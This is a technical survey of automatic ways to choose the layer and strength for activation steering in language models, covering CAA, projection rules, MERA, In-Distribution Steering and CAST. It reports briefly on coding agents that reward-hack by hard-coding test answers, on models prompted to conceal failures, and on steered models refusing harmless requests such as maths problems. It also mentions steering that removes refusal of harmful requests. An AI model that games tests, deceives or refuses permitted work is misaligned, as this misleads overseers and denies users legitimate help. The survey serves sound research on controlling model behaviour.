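# Adaptive and automatic choice of layer and strength in activation steering

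## Why layer and strength are hard to choose

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. Researchers first find a direction in the model's internal numbers that is associated with some behaviour, such as refusing requests or agreeing with whatever the user says. While the model works out its answer, they add that direction to the internal numbers to make the behaviour more likely, or subtract it to make the behaviour less likely. The technique takes little compute. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), building a steering direction took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while finetuning the same model took ten minutes on two.

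Activation steering requires choosing the layer at which to add the direction and how much of it to add. Neither choice has a safe default. Adding too little has no effect, while adding too much can turn the output into gibberish. A setting that works on one prompt may also fail on another or push the model the wrong way. A good deal of later research aims to automate both choices.

### Activations and the residual stream

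A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta often used in steering experiments, the list has 4,096 entries and the model revises it in 32 successive layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation can be pictured as an arrow with a length (its norm) and a direction. Steering is based on the idea that concepts such as honesty or refusal correspond, at least roughly, to directions.

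A layer does not overwrite the activation it receives; it adds to it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. In the models that *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) analyses, each part reads a copy of the running sum, rescaled to a standard size, and adds its own output back. If h is the sum that enters a layer, a the output of attention and m the output of the feed-forward part, the next layer receives h + a + m. This running sum is the residual stream. Every later layer reads from it, so a change made there reaches everything downstream, and that makes it the usual place to steer:

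h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and v is the steering vector, the direction that produces the behaviour. The steering strength α multiplies v before the addition, and a negative α steers away from the behaviour. Fixed steering, the baseline that any automatic method has to beat, uses the same layer and the same α for every prompt and token.

### Building the vector

The most common recipe for v is a difference of means: average the activations on examples that show the behaviour, average them on examples that don't, and subtract. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, is the standard form. Their raw material is multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. A question about short-sightedness, for instance, offers one dollar for taking a quiz now or two dollars for taking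 it in a week. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and recorded the activation at the letter. Over N questions, with a⁺ for the run that ends in the behaviour and a⁻ for the run that ends in its opposite,

v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

The two runs differ only in the last letter, so subtracting their activations cancels most of the information about topic and wording. Averaging over hundreds of questions then reduces the noise. During generation, CAA adds αv at every token after the user's prompt.

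Each layer yields its own v, but not all of these vectors are useful. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations and found that the two kinds of answer start to separate about a third of the way through the network. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, the separation appears suddenly at layer 10. Before that point, the activations contain little of the distinction that a steering vector is meant to change. The last layers have a different problem. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models do arithmetic, leaves them out because their activations should mostly reflect the token the model is about to output, and no longer the computation behind it.

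### The same strength at two layers

The choice of layer also changes how much effect a given strength has. Suppose a toy model's activations have just two numbers, the steering vector is v = (1, 0) and the strength is α = 5, so steering adds (5, 0). At an early layer, the activation is h = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Steering changes it to (5.6, 0.8), and its angle from the first axis falls from 53 degrees to 8. At a late layer, the activation is (60, 80), which has length 100. Steering changes it to (65, 80), which turns it by only about two degrees. Each layer rescales its input, so the rest of the computation depends on the size of the change relative to the activation. The same α therefore has a much larger effect at the layer with small activations.

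Real models show gaps of this size. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reports growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, which compounds to roughly a factor of eight over 48 layers. Norms grow much faster in some newer models. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports a rise from 0.7 to 93.1 in Llama-3.1-8B, and increases of 90 to 190 times across its Qwen and Llama models, but only about five times in Gemma2-2B and seven in Pythia-12B. Strengths don't transfer between models either. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* reports that activations in GPT-J and Pythia are 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as those in Llama at the same layer.

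Two methods put strengths on a common scale across layers, but someone still has to choose the strength. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, leave the difference of means at its natural length. A vector taken from a layer with long activations tends to be long itself, so α = 1 means roughly the same thing at every layer. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, rescale v to length 1 and multiply it by the length of each token's activation, so α = 0.2 always adds a vector one fifth as long as the activation. To choose α, they try eleven values between 0 and 1 and keep the one that scores best, at a layer they fixed beforehand for each model.

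### What a sweep costs

Researchers usually pick a layer or strength with a sweep, in which they try many options, score each on held-out examples and keep the best. Panickssery and colleagues swept all layers with strengths of −1 and 1 on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-parameter one. They chose the range of strengths more informally, capping it where the text still read well, because both GPT-4 and human readers rated free-form answers worse at larger multipliers.

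Even on average, one setting did not suit every behaviour. Two vectors were each added at layer 13 of the larger model with strength 1. The corrigibility vector (for willingness to accept changes to one's goals) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. The sycophancy vector lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much work a thorough search takes today. They tried 22 layers with five strengths each (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10), or 110 steered runs for every behaviour in every model. With free-form answers, each run produces 32 validation responses, so a second language model has to grade 3,520 texts per behaviour, once for the behaviour and once for fluency. The fluency grade is needed because strong steering often produces broken text that a grader can mistake for, say, hallucination. They therefore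 kept a setting only if more than 28 of its 32 responses were at least passably fluent. Because the best layer often differs between behaviours and between models, the search has to be repeated for each new combination.

They also found a shortcut for the layer half of the search. For each layer they measured the projection of every training activation, meaning how far it extends along the steering direction, and compared the group that shows the behaviour (+) with the group that doesn't (−):

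d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

d′ is the gap between the two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. Computing it needs no extra runs, because it uses the same activations used to compute v. On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83% of the full sweep's gain. Trying the top three layers recovered 97%, with 15 runs instead of 110.

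Results on free-form answers depended more on how the vector was computed. The top layer recovered 89% when the vector was averaged over all response tokens, but only 33% when it came from the last token. The medians also include some poor individual results. For hallucination in Gemma-2-9B, the top three layers raised the share of matching multiple-choice answers from 0.32 to 0.76, while the full sweep reached 0.96.

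The search requires less computation with the shortcut, but its goal is still to find the single setting with the best average score on the validation examples. We need a score for each input to see how much the results differ between inputs.

### Steerability and the findings of Tan and colleagues

Tan and colleagues supplied such a score in 2024, and most later work on the reliability of steering starts from their results. Before a model picks its next token it gives every candidate a raw score, a logit. On a multiple-choice question, Tan and colleagues measure how far the model leans towards the behaviour as

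m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(answer without it)

They computed m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. The slope of that line is the steerability. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of strength adds 2 to m, which multiplies the odds of the target answer over the other by e², or about 7.4. A slope near zero means steering has little effect, and a negative slope means increasing the strength lowers those odds.

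The study covered 40 datasets. Most came from Model-Written Evaluations, a large collection of questions that a language model generated to test for personas and risky traits in other models. The study used 40% of each dataset's questions to build a CAA vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. The main models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

Steerability varied widely between questions in the same dataset. Every behaviour had some questions with a negative slope, meaning that steering moved them the wrong way, and in several datasets this happened for nearly half of the inputs. Some datasets split into two clusters of questions, one of which could have negative steerability, so the dataset's average described very few of its questions.

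Part of the variation had a superficial cause. Many vectors worked better towards one answer letter or word than the other, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that A and B, and likewise Yes and No, stood for the target answer equally often. Steering towards B was easier on a dataset about accepting a neutral change of goal, while steering towards A was easier on one about the model's awareness of being a language model. These biases accounted for much of the variation on some datasets, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

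The results also indicate a limit to what a better choice of layer or strength could achieve. Datasets that steered well in Llama tended to steer well in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, although the models differ in size, design and training data. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the behaviour and the examples that define it. For example, if v encodes a preference for the letter B, choosing α well only sets the strength of that preference more precisely.

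Tan and colleagues swept every layer and found that the best one was "remarkably consistent" across datasets: layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen. To check whether the datasets that were hard to steer needed a different layer, they repeated the sweep on the worst of them and found the same best layer for almost all. Xenos and colleagues still cite this result to support using one layer per model.

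Those sweeps, though, rank layers by the average response over a whole dataset. Suppose three questions have slopes of 4, 4 and −2 at layer 13, and slopes of 1, 1 and 1 at layer 18. The averages are 2 and 1, so the sweep picks layer 13, and steering backfires on the third question even though it would have worked at layer 18. Later papers also dispute that the best layer is stable. Hundia and colleagues report that it shifts between behaviours, and *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports that it shifts from one input to the next within a behaviour. Steering remained unreliable in newer and larger models. With CAA at the best fixed layer of Qwen3-32B, Gadgil and colleagues found a positive slope on only 52% of test questions, averaged over 13 behaviours.

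### Where, how strongly, and whether at all

When fixed steering fails on an input, the vector may have entered at the wrong layer, the strength may have been wrong, or the input may have needed no steering in the first place. One formula has room for all of these. At a layer ℓ(x) that may depend on the input x,

h′ = h + g(x) · α(x) · v

where g(x) is a gate, a small function of the activation that decides whether, or how much, to steer. Fixed steering sets g to 1 and keeps α and ℓ constant. The automatic methods let one or more of the three vary, some of them from token to token.

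The layer ℓ sets where to steer, the strength α sets how strongly, and the gate determines whether to steer at all. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives theoretical grounds for expecting the best α to change with the prompt. A gate is useful because a vector that makes a model refuse to write malware should not make it refuse to give out a recipe. If an input has a negative slope at the chosen layer, a larger positive α makes the result worse, so the options are to leave that input unsteered or to steer at another layer. The three decisions overlap, since a strength rule that can return zero also acts as a gate.

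Adaptive steering needs a signal that distinguishes one input from another. Hundia and colleagues tested one candidate, whether the projection of the model's answer after steering shows if steering succeeded on that example. They scored the agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. On multiple-choice questions, the coefficient was between 0.92 and 1.00 for three behaviours, but between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy. On free-form answers, it varied widely with the behaviour, the model and how they built the vector. A signal that works well on single-letter answers may therefore be of little use on ordinary text, and much of the evidence on adaptive steering comes from single-letter answers.

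We judge each method by whether it improves control on unseen inputs for the same loss of capability, and by which values someone must still set by hand. We measure control by both the average effect and the share of inputs that move in the intended direction, because a method can improve the first without changing the second.

Testing on unseen inputs matters because a search over settings will always find something that fits the examples it searched. Xenos and colleagues cross-validated two parameters of their method, but they chose the strength that scored highest on their personality and emotion benchmarks. They did the same for the competing methods, so the ranking is reasonably fair, though the scores are probably somewhat inflated.

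Steering can reduce a model's fluency, knowledge or reasoning. Unless this loss is held equal, we can't tell whether one setting is better aimed than another or just stronger, since stronger steering often produces more of the behaviour. Xenos and colleagues address this by counting only settings where fluency and adherence to the prompt both stay above 85%.

Automating the choice of layer or strength often moves the tuning to other hand-set values, which are easy to overlook. A rule that computes α for each token, for example, may introduce a threshold or target value that needs its own sweep. This matters less if one default works for many behaviours. The method of Xenos and colleagues has two such parameters besides layer and strength. With both at one shared setting, it still beat every rival steering method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. But on AxBench, a benchmark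 of many open-ended concepts, tuning them for each concept raised scores by a further 0.14 to 0.19 points on a two-point scale.

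## Mean-centring and projection-based steering

If a steering vector points partly in an irrelevant direction, no choice of layer or strength will make it precise. Mean-centring, introduced in 2023, removes one common source of this error. Later methods keep the vector unchanged but vary how much of it they add. They measure how far each token's activation already extends along the steering direction, and move it only as far as a rule requires.

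### Removing the shared offset

Activations do not scatter evenly around zero. In many models they have a large component in common, so two activations tend to point roughly the same way even when they come from unrelated texts. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe how this contaminates a steering vector. They write the activation xᵢ for one example of a behaviour as a sum:

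xᵢ = cᵢf + b + nᵢ

Here f is the direction of the behaviour, cᵢ is how strongly the example expresses it, b is the shared offset and nᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that example. Averaging over many examples cancels most of the nᵢ and leaves cf + b, where c is the average of the cᵢ. Anyone who steers with this average also adds b, which has nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose b = (10, 0) and cf = (0, 1). The average is (10, 1), which lies within six degrees of the offset and almost at right angles to the behaviour. Mean-centring estimates b by averaging activations over general text, then subtracts it:

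v = mean(activations on the behaviour) − mean(activations on general text)

A difference of means, as in CAA, does not need mean-centring because both averages contain b, which the subtraction cancels. Mean-centring is useful when a behaviour has no obvious opposite to subtract, as with fantasy fiction. Jorgensen and colleagues built vectors from fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and checked which words ranked highest for each vector at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL. Without centring, the top five words for all three vectors were "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the top words included "enchanted" and "mystical" for the fantasy vector, and "victorious" and "triumph" for the sports vector.

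Jorgensen and colleagues then steered with centred vectors in three experiments. In the first, GPT-2 Small completed 95 toxic comments from their opening halves. A centred vector built from affectionate text made the completions less toxic and more positive than the uncentred version did. It also outperformed a vector made by subtracting the prompt "Hate" from the prompt "Love". However, they measured only toxicity and sentiment, and some of the steered samples they print are barely readable, including one that contains "BUT I LOVE ME SO I LOVE LOVE".

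In the second experiment, steering half-finished stories towards a different genre made that genre's characteristic words more frequent and those of the original genre rarer. The third used function vectors, which trigger a task such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15 of GPT-J, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly through large gains on naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring helped at this model's best layer and at most others, but not all. Jorgensen and colleagues' measurements of the shared offset did not predict which layers gained, although they had suspected that centring would help most where the offset was largest.

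Mean-centring still required a sweep to set the strength. The best strengths in the toxicity experiment were 65 for the affectionate vector, 80 for one built from non-toxic comments and 5 for "Love" minus "Hate". For the stories, the strength was 60 at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, and for one example in Llama-2-7B it was 3 at layer 25. Centring corrects the direction of v at a given layer, but it doesn't show which layer's v has the most effect on the output or how far a particular token's activation needs to move.

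### Setting the projection instead of adding a constant

Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1, so that a token's projection is p = u · h. Adding αu raises every token's projection by exactly α. Suppose activations with the wanted behaviour usually have projections above 1, and three tokens have projections of −3, 0.5 and 2. A strength of 4 moves them to 1, 4.5 and 6. The first token only just reaches 1, while the third is raised by the same amount even though it was already above 1.

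The alternative is to choose the new projection p′ and add whatever is necessary to reach it:

h′ = h + (p′ − p)u

Fixed steering is the special case p′ = p + α. The simplest rule of the kind above sets p′ = 0 for every token, which erases the direction altogether. *Angular Steering* (2025) calls this rule directional ablation, though it also works with rotations that keep an activation's length unchanged.

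A gentler option is to change the projection p only for tokens where it crosses a threshold τ. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap, p′ = min(p, τ), to suppress an unwanted behaviour and a floor, p′ = max(p, τ), to ensure a wanted one. The target was reward hacking, in which a coding agent passes its tests by cheating, such as by hard-coding the expected answers. During the agent's reasoning, the projection was especially volatile just before a hack. A cap suits that pattern because it removes brief spikes without shifting the long stretches of ordinary reasoning between them. The paper reports that the interventions significantly reduced hacking without a correspondingly large loss of coherence or capability.

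### The target and mirror rules

A floor brings a token just to the threshold. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, go further and move it well past. They first train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate activations from responses with and without a trait. The classifier supplies both the steering direction and a boundary m, the projection at which the two classes are equally likely. Both of their rules leave a token alone if p is at least m. Below m, the target rule sends every token to the same place:

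p′ = μ + kσ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the projections of responses with the trait, and k says how many standard deviations past the average to aim. The mirror rule instead reflects the token across the boundary:

p′ = p + 2k(m − p)

With m = 1 and k = 1, a token at −3 is 4 below the boundary, so it moves by 8 and lands at 5. A token at 0.5 moves by 1 and lands at 1.5, and a token at 2 does not move. The table shows each rule applied to the same three tokens.

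| Rule | Token at −3 | Token at 0.5 | Token at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition, α = 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor at 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Target of 6, boundary at 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Mirror, boundary at 1, k = 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The target rule has a sharp jump at the boundary, moving a token at 0.99 to 6 but leaving one at 1.01 unchanged. Under the mirror rule, the push shrinks to nothing as a token nears the boundary, so a small error that puts a token on the wrong side does little harm.

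Herbster and colleagues tested the rules on models whose system prompt told them either to conceal a failure, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, or to respond coldly to people in distress. Steering was meant to restore honesty or compassion despite the prompt. Another language model graded each answer for the trait and for coherence, both out of 100. The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B. The MMLU columns show the change in points on a broad multiple-choice knowledge exam, on which the unsteered model scored 82.2%.

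| | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Fixed steering | 75 | 89 | −13 | 78 | 87 | −7 |
| Target rule | 77 | 87 | −16 | 75 | 91 | −4 |
| Mirror rule | 62 | 89 | −3 | 71 | 95 | 0 |
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |

The new rules did not give more control than fixed steering. The mirror rule gave less control on both traits but preserved far more of the model's knowledge. In Qwen3.6-27B, fixed steering scored 80 on honesty, against 66 for the target rule and 54 for the mirror rule, although both rules beat it on compassion. These results are all averages over the test prompts, so they don't show how many individual answers got worse.

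The target rule lost 16 points on MMLU, more than the fixed steering it was meant to improve on. Herbster and colleagues traced the loss to the boundary, which they had fitted to honest and dishonest answers in role-play scenarios. In Llama, the activations for ordinary exam questions fall around or below that boundary, so the target rule classed harmless text as dishonest and moved its activations a long way. The mirror rule uses the same boundary but moves each token in proportion to how far it falls below the boundary, which probably explains why it lost only 3 points.

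The benefit was clearer in long conversations. Over ten turns with a distressed user, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18% under fixed steering. It rose less under the target rule and stayed stable under the mirror rule. Both rules also worked over a wider range of settings than fixed steering, whose output deteriorated sharply when the layer or strength was slightly off. Neither rule added measurable delay.

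Some of the other gains seem to come from the vector rather than the rule. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the honesty vector raised the score from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule, 77.1% with fixed steering and 75.5% with the mirror rule. Herbster and colleagues also steered the deceivers in Among Us, a social deduction game, and the honest side's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. They did not test fixed steering here, reasoning that the other two restore honesty without measurable loss of capability. But the same vector had lowered the MMLU score by 16 points with the target rule, so worse play by the deceivers may account for part of the 95% win rate.

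The factor k replaces α as the number to tune. The best k for the mirror rule was 3 or 4, so in practice the rule moves a token three or four times as far as mirroring would. With k = 4, the token at −3 would land at 29. For the target rule, the best k was 24 or 36 standard deviations. These values are less extreme than they sound because σ measures the spread of averages over whole responses, which vary much less than single tokens. For honesty, the best k was the largest value tried for both rules and both models, so the true optimum may be higher. Choosing the layer still requires a sweep for each model. The best was layer 26 or 29 out of 80 in Llama and layer 32 out of 64 in Qwen.

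### MERA: the smallest shift that lowers the predicted error

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, derive the steering strength from the explicit goal of making the model answer more questions correctly. Their method, MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention), has four steps.

The method trains a linear error probe at every layer. For each training question, it records the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It then fits a function w · h that predicts this error from the layer's activation h. Moving the activation along w raises the predicted error, so steering should move it in the opposite direction.

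**Find the smallest sufficient shift.** Given a threshold τ for acceptable predicted error, they look for the shortest vector v that satisfies

w · (h + v) ≤ τ

If w · h is already at or below τ, the shortest vector is zero. Otherwise v must lie along w, because any sideways component would add length without changing the prediction. Setting v = cw and solving w · h + c‖w‖² = τ gives

v = ((τ − w · h) / ‖w‖²) w

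For example, with w = (0.3, 0.4), h = (1, 1) and τ = 0.2, the predicted error is 0.7 and ‖w‖² is 0.25, so c = −2 and v = (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation is (0.4, 0.2), and its predicted error is exactly 0.2. MERA therefore caps the projection along the error direction. The paper also gives a one-line version of the formula, but a sign error makes it return zero exactly when steering is needed, so implementations should use the version here.

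**Calibrate the threshold.** A predicted error of 0.2 doesn't guarantee a real one of 0.2, so they choose τ by its actual effect. They try ten or so candidate thresholds on separate questions, 250 for most tasks, and measure how much each one changes accuracy. A candidate qualifies only if its gain exceeds a minimum ε plus a safety margin:

margin = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)

K is the number of candidates, N the number of calibration questions and δ the accepted risk of a false positive. The margin allows for chance, which matters more with many candidates and few questions. With K = 10, N = 250 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 12.3 percentage points.

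**Steer or abstain.** MERA uses the qualifying threshold with the largest gain. If none qualifies, it leaves the model unsteered for the whole task.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold raises average performance by more than ε on new questions from the same source. It holds if the calibration questions are independent draws from that source, and it applies to one model, one task and one performance measure. Because it concerns the average, steering may still spoil some correct answers as long as it corrects more wrong ones. The guarantee does not cover other kinds of prompt, fluency or unrelated abilities, and Hedström and colleagues warn that steering for one task may damage these.

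Even within those limits, the 99% figure is less secure than it looks. The proof assumes a score between 0 and 1 for each question, but MERA calibrates on the change in accuracy, which can be −1, 0 or 1 for a single question. The same inequality then requires a margin twice as wide, about 25 points. Some reported results don't fit even the narrower margin. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B model already scored 90% on a sentiment task, which leaves almost no room for a gain of more than 12 points, yet MERA steered it and accuracy rose by 2 points. The experiments may have used a looser criterion than the formula.

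They tested six small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on five classification tasks, and read the model's answer in two ways. Their score, steering performance impact (SPI), is the share of the possible gain that steering achieves or, when accuracy falls, the share of existing accuracy that it destroys. A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, and a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5. By SPI, 24 of the 60 combinations of model, task and reading method improved, 34 did not change and two got worse, each by only 0.01. Most of the unchanged results came from the two subsets of MMLU. The method did well at avoiding harm by this score, whereas fixed steering with similar vectors often lowered accuracy. However, a separate table of raw accuracy changes shows drops of up to four points in cases that the SPI table lists as unchanged.

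The results suggest that MERA often corrected a bias towards one label without improving the model's judgement of individual questions, which may explain some of the largest gains. On a yes/no task about financial news, where 67.5% of the correct answers are "No", the models started between 33% and 64%. When their answers were read at the end of the prompt, all six finished between 66% and 70% after steering, about what a model would score by answering "No" every time. On spam detection, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct went from 10.8% to about 89%, almost exactly the change that would result from switching from always giving the rare label to always giving the common one. These gains in accuracy are real, but they are weak evidence that the rule finds the right strength for each input. Sentiment is a partial exception, because the same Qwen model rose from 7% to about 72%, well above the 55% share of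 the most common label.

The comparison also favours MERA because MERA acted at every layer, while the fixed difference-of-means baseline acted only at the layer that the probe rated best. In the paper's ablation, steering at all layers worked better than steering at one, so part of MERA's advantage may come from the number of layers.

### In-Distribution Steering: the largest push that stays normal

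MERA makes the smallest change that meets its goal, whereas *In-Distribution Steering*, by Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), steers as strongly as possible while the activation still looks like a normal example of the behaviour. They reason that text breaks down when steering moves activations into regions the model never reaches by itself.

They collect activations at the last token of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour unprompted, and of prompts on which it doesn't. The difference of means gives v. To define "normal", they compress the activations to the few directions in which they vary most, keeping 40% of the total variance, and compute the Mahalanobis distance from the centre μ of the examples with the behaviour:

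d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the examples spread in each direction. A step of the same size counts for less in directions where the examples vary more. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the examples fall. For each token and layer, α is the largest value that keeps d(h + αv) within ε. Since d² is quadratic in α, the quadratic formula gives α without a search.

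A two-dimensional example shows how α depends on the token. Let the examples centre on (4, 0) and spread equally in all directions, so that the allowed region is a circle of radius 2, and let v = (1, 0). A token at (−3, 0) moves to the far edge at (6, 0), so α = 9. A token at (−3, 1.2) moves to the far edge at (5.6, 1.2), where the circle is narrower, so α = 8.6. A token at (−3, 3) cannot reach the circle by moving along v, so the rule moves it to the point on its path closest to the circle, (4, 3), with α = 7. A token at (8, 0) is already past the far edge, so the rule moves it back with α = −2. Unlike the target and mirror rules, this rule does not exempt tokens that already show the behaviour, so it moves those to the edge too.

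Vogels and colleagues choose layers with a separate test. They use each layer's vector to classify the data it came from, and steer only at layers where the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, exceeds 0.7. They kept all these settings the same for six models and every dataset, which is a practical advantage over methods that need a new sweep for each behaviour.

On seven datasets with single-token answers, In-Distribution Steering had an average SPI of 0.38 over the six models, against 0.32 for MERA's rule and 0.20 for CAA with strength 1.5. However, it failed badly in some cases. On MMLU, it scored −0.49 with Qwen-2.5-7B, which means the model lost about half of its correct answers. Keeping activations within a normal range evidently does not ensure that steering helps.

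The gap was wider on open-ended text, at 0.55 for In-Distribution Steering, 0.32 for CAA with strength 1 and 0.18 for MERA's rule. In some cases MERA's rule also produced text that had broken down completely, but the comparison did not test the full MERA method. Vogels and colleagues calibrated the rule's threshold only on spam messages and reused it for every task, so the rule lacked the per-task calibration that determines when to abstain.

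How In-Distribution Steering compares with CAA depends on the behaviour. At stopping models from refusing harmful requests, CAA with strength 1 scored 0.84 and In-Distribution Steering 0.86. CAA's text was more natural, with an average perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text) of 5.1 against 5.8. At producing short-sighted answers, CAA scored only 0.05 and In-Distribution Steering 0.52. This larger gap may be partly because the adaptive rule steered harder. In Gemma-2-2B, its average strength over layers and tokens was four times that of CAA on short-sightedness, but only one and a half times on refusal. At strength 1.5, CAA matched In-Distribution Steering on short-sightedness in that model, though not in the other five. Vogels and colleagues tried no fixed strength above 1.5, and higher strengths might have narrowed the gap.

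### Where the thresholds come from

Each of these rules replaces a fixed α with a boundary, target or limit that must itself be chosen. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) documents one such choice in detail. It studies a direction that separates a chatbot's usual assistant persona from characters such as hermits and ghosts. Its method, activation capping, sets a floor in the sense used above, which stops the projection from falling too far below the assistant's normal range. The researchers estimated that range by projecting 912,000 responses onto the direction, some in the usual persona and some in other roles. They then tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the floor. The 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving capability, and it is also close to the average for ordinary assistant responses.

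Choosing the layers took a separate sweep. Capping was useful only when applied to several layers at once, and it worked best on 8 adjacent layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B. Meek and colleagues likewise compared several thresholds for their cap, chosen to separate the projections of hacking from those of other reasoning.

| Method | Decided automatically for each token | Still chosen by hand or by sweep |
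|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring (Jorgensen and colleagues) | Nothing | Layer, strength, sample of general text |
| Cap or floor (Meek and colleagues) | Whether to steer and how far | Threshold, layer |
| Activation capping (*The Assistant Axis*) | Whether to steer and how far | Percentile for the floor, range of layers |
| Target rule (Herbster and colleagues) | Whether to steer and how far | Distance of the target, layer; the boundary depends on the training examples |
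| Mirror rule (Herbster and colleagues) | Whether to steer and how far | Factor k, layer; the boundary depends on the training examples |
| MERA (Hedström and colleagues) | Whether to steer and how far | Accepted risk δ, minimum gain ε, candidate thresholds; calibration needs labelled questions for each task |
| In-Distribution Steering (Vogels and colleagues) | How far | Distance limit, share of variance kept, F1 cut-off for layers |

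A percentile or a predicted error is easier to transfer between models than a raw strength such as 65 or 5, because it does not depend on the magnitude of the activations. However, it is still sensitive to the examples used to compute it. Herbster and colleagues fitted their honesty boundary to role-play and found that exam questions fell on the wrong side of it. Projecting a sample of ordinary text onto the steering direction before setting the boundary would be an easy way to catch this problem.

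## Steering only some inputs and tokens: CAST and DSAS

The projection rules use the same direction to measure whether a token needs steering and to steer it. This can fall short for refusal, for example, because a projection onto the refusal direction measures how far the model is already refusing, while a useful gate has to detect requests that the model should refuse. Conditional activation steering (CAST) and dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) therefore leave the steering vector unchanged and use a second vector or a small classifier to determine whether to add it.

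### CAST: one decision per prompt

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, found that adding a refusal vector to Qwen 1.5 1.8B raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 46% to 100%, but also raised the rate on harmless prompts from 0% to 96%. For example, the steered model refused to name two countries that use the euro. To avoid this, CAST adds the vector only when the prompt passes a test.

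The test uses a condition vector c, which represents a kind of prompt instead of a kind of answer. Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, centred the averages, and took the direction along which they varied most. For a new prompt with activation h, CAST computes the cosine between h and the part of h that lies along c. This works out to the absolute value of the cosine between h and c:

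s = |c · h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖)

In practice, CAST also passes the part along c through a non-linear function to make the scores more predictable. The gate g is 1 if s is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. At some layers harmful prompts have lower scores, so the inequality must be reversed. CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If g is 1, it adds αv to every token the model then generates.

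On 450 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, the gated Qwen model refused 91% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Across seven models, the refusal rate on harmless prompts was between 1.8% and 6.8% with the gate and between 46% and 99% without it. The gate missed some harmful prompts. Hermes 2 Pro, for instance, refused 98% of harmful prompts with the ungated vector and 83% with the gated one.

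Developers can also combine conditions, so that a model refuses a prompt if it contains hate speech or asks a legal question. They can reverse the inequality so that the model refuses everything except one topic. The reversed rule worked better for topics that differ sharply from the rest, and it restricted a model to hate speech more reliably than to legal opinions.

These tests were easier for the gate because the test prompts resembled its training prompts. The harmless prompts in both sets came from Alpaca, and the harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on Sorry-Bench, the source of the harmful test prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that on less familiar prompts, from the maths problem sets MATH and GSM8K, accuracy with CAST fell to 0% in every model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the problems were on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused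 to solve them.

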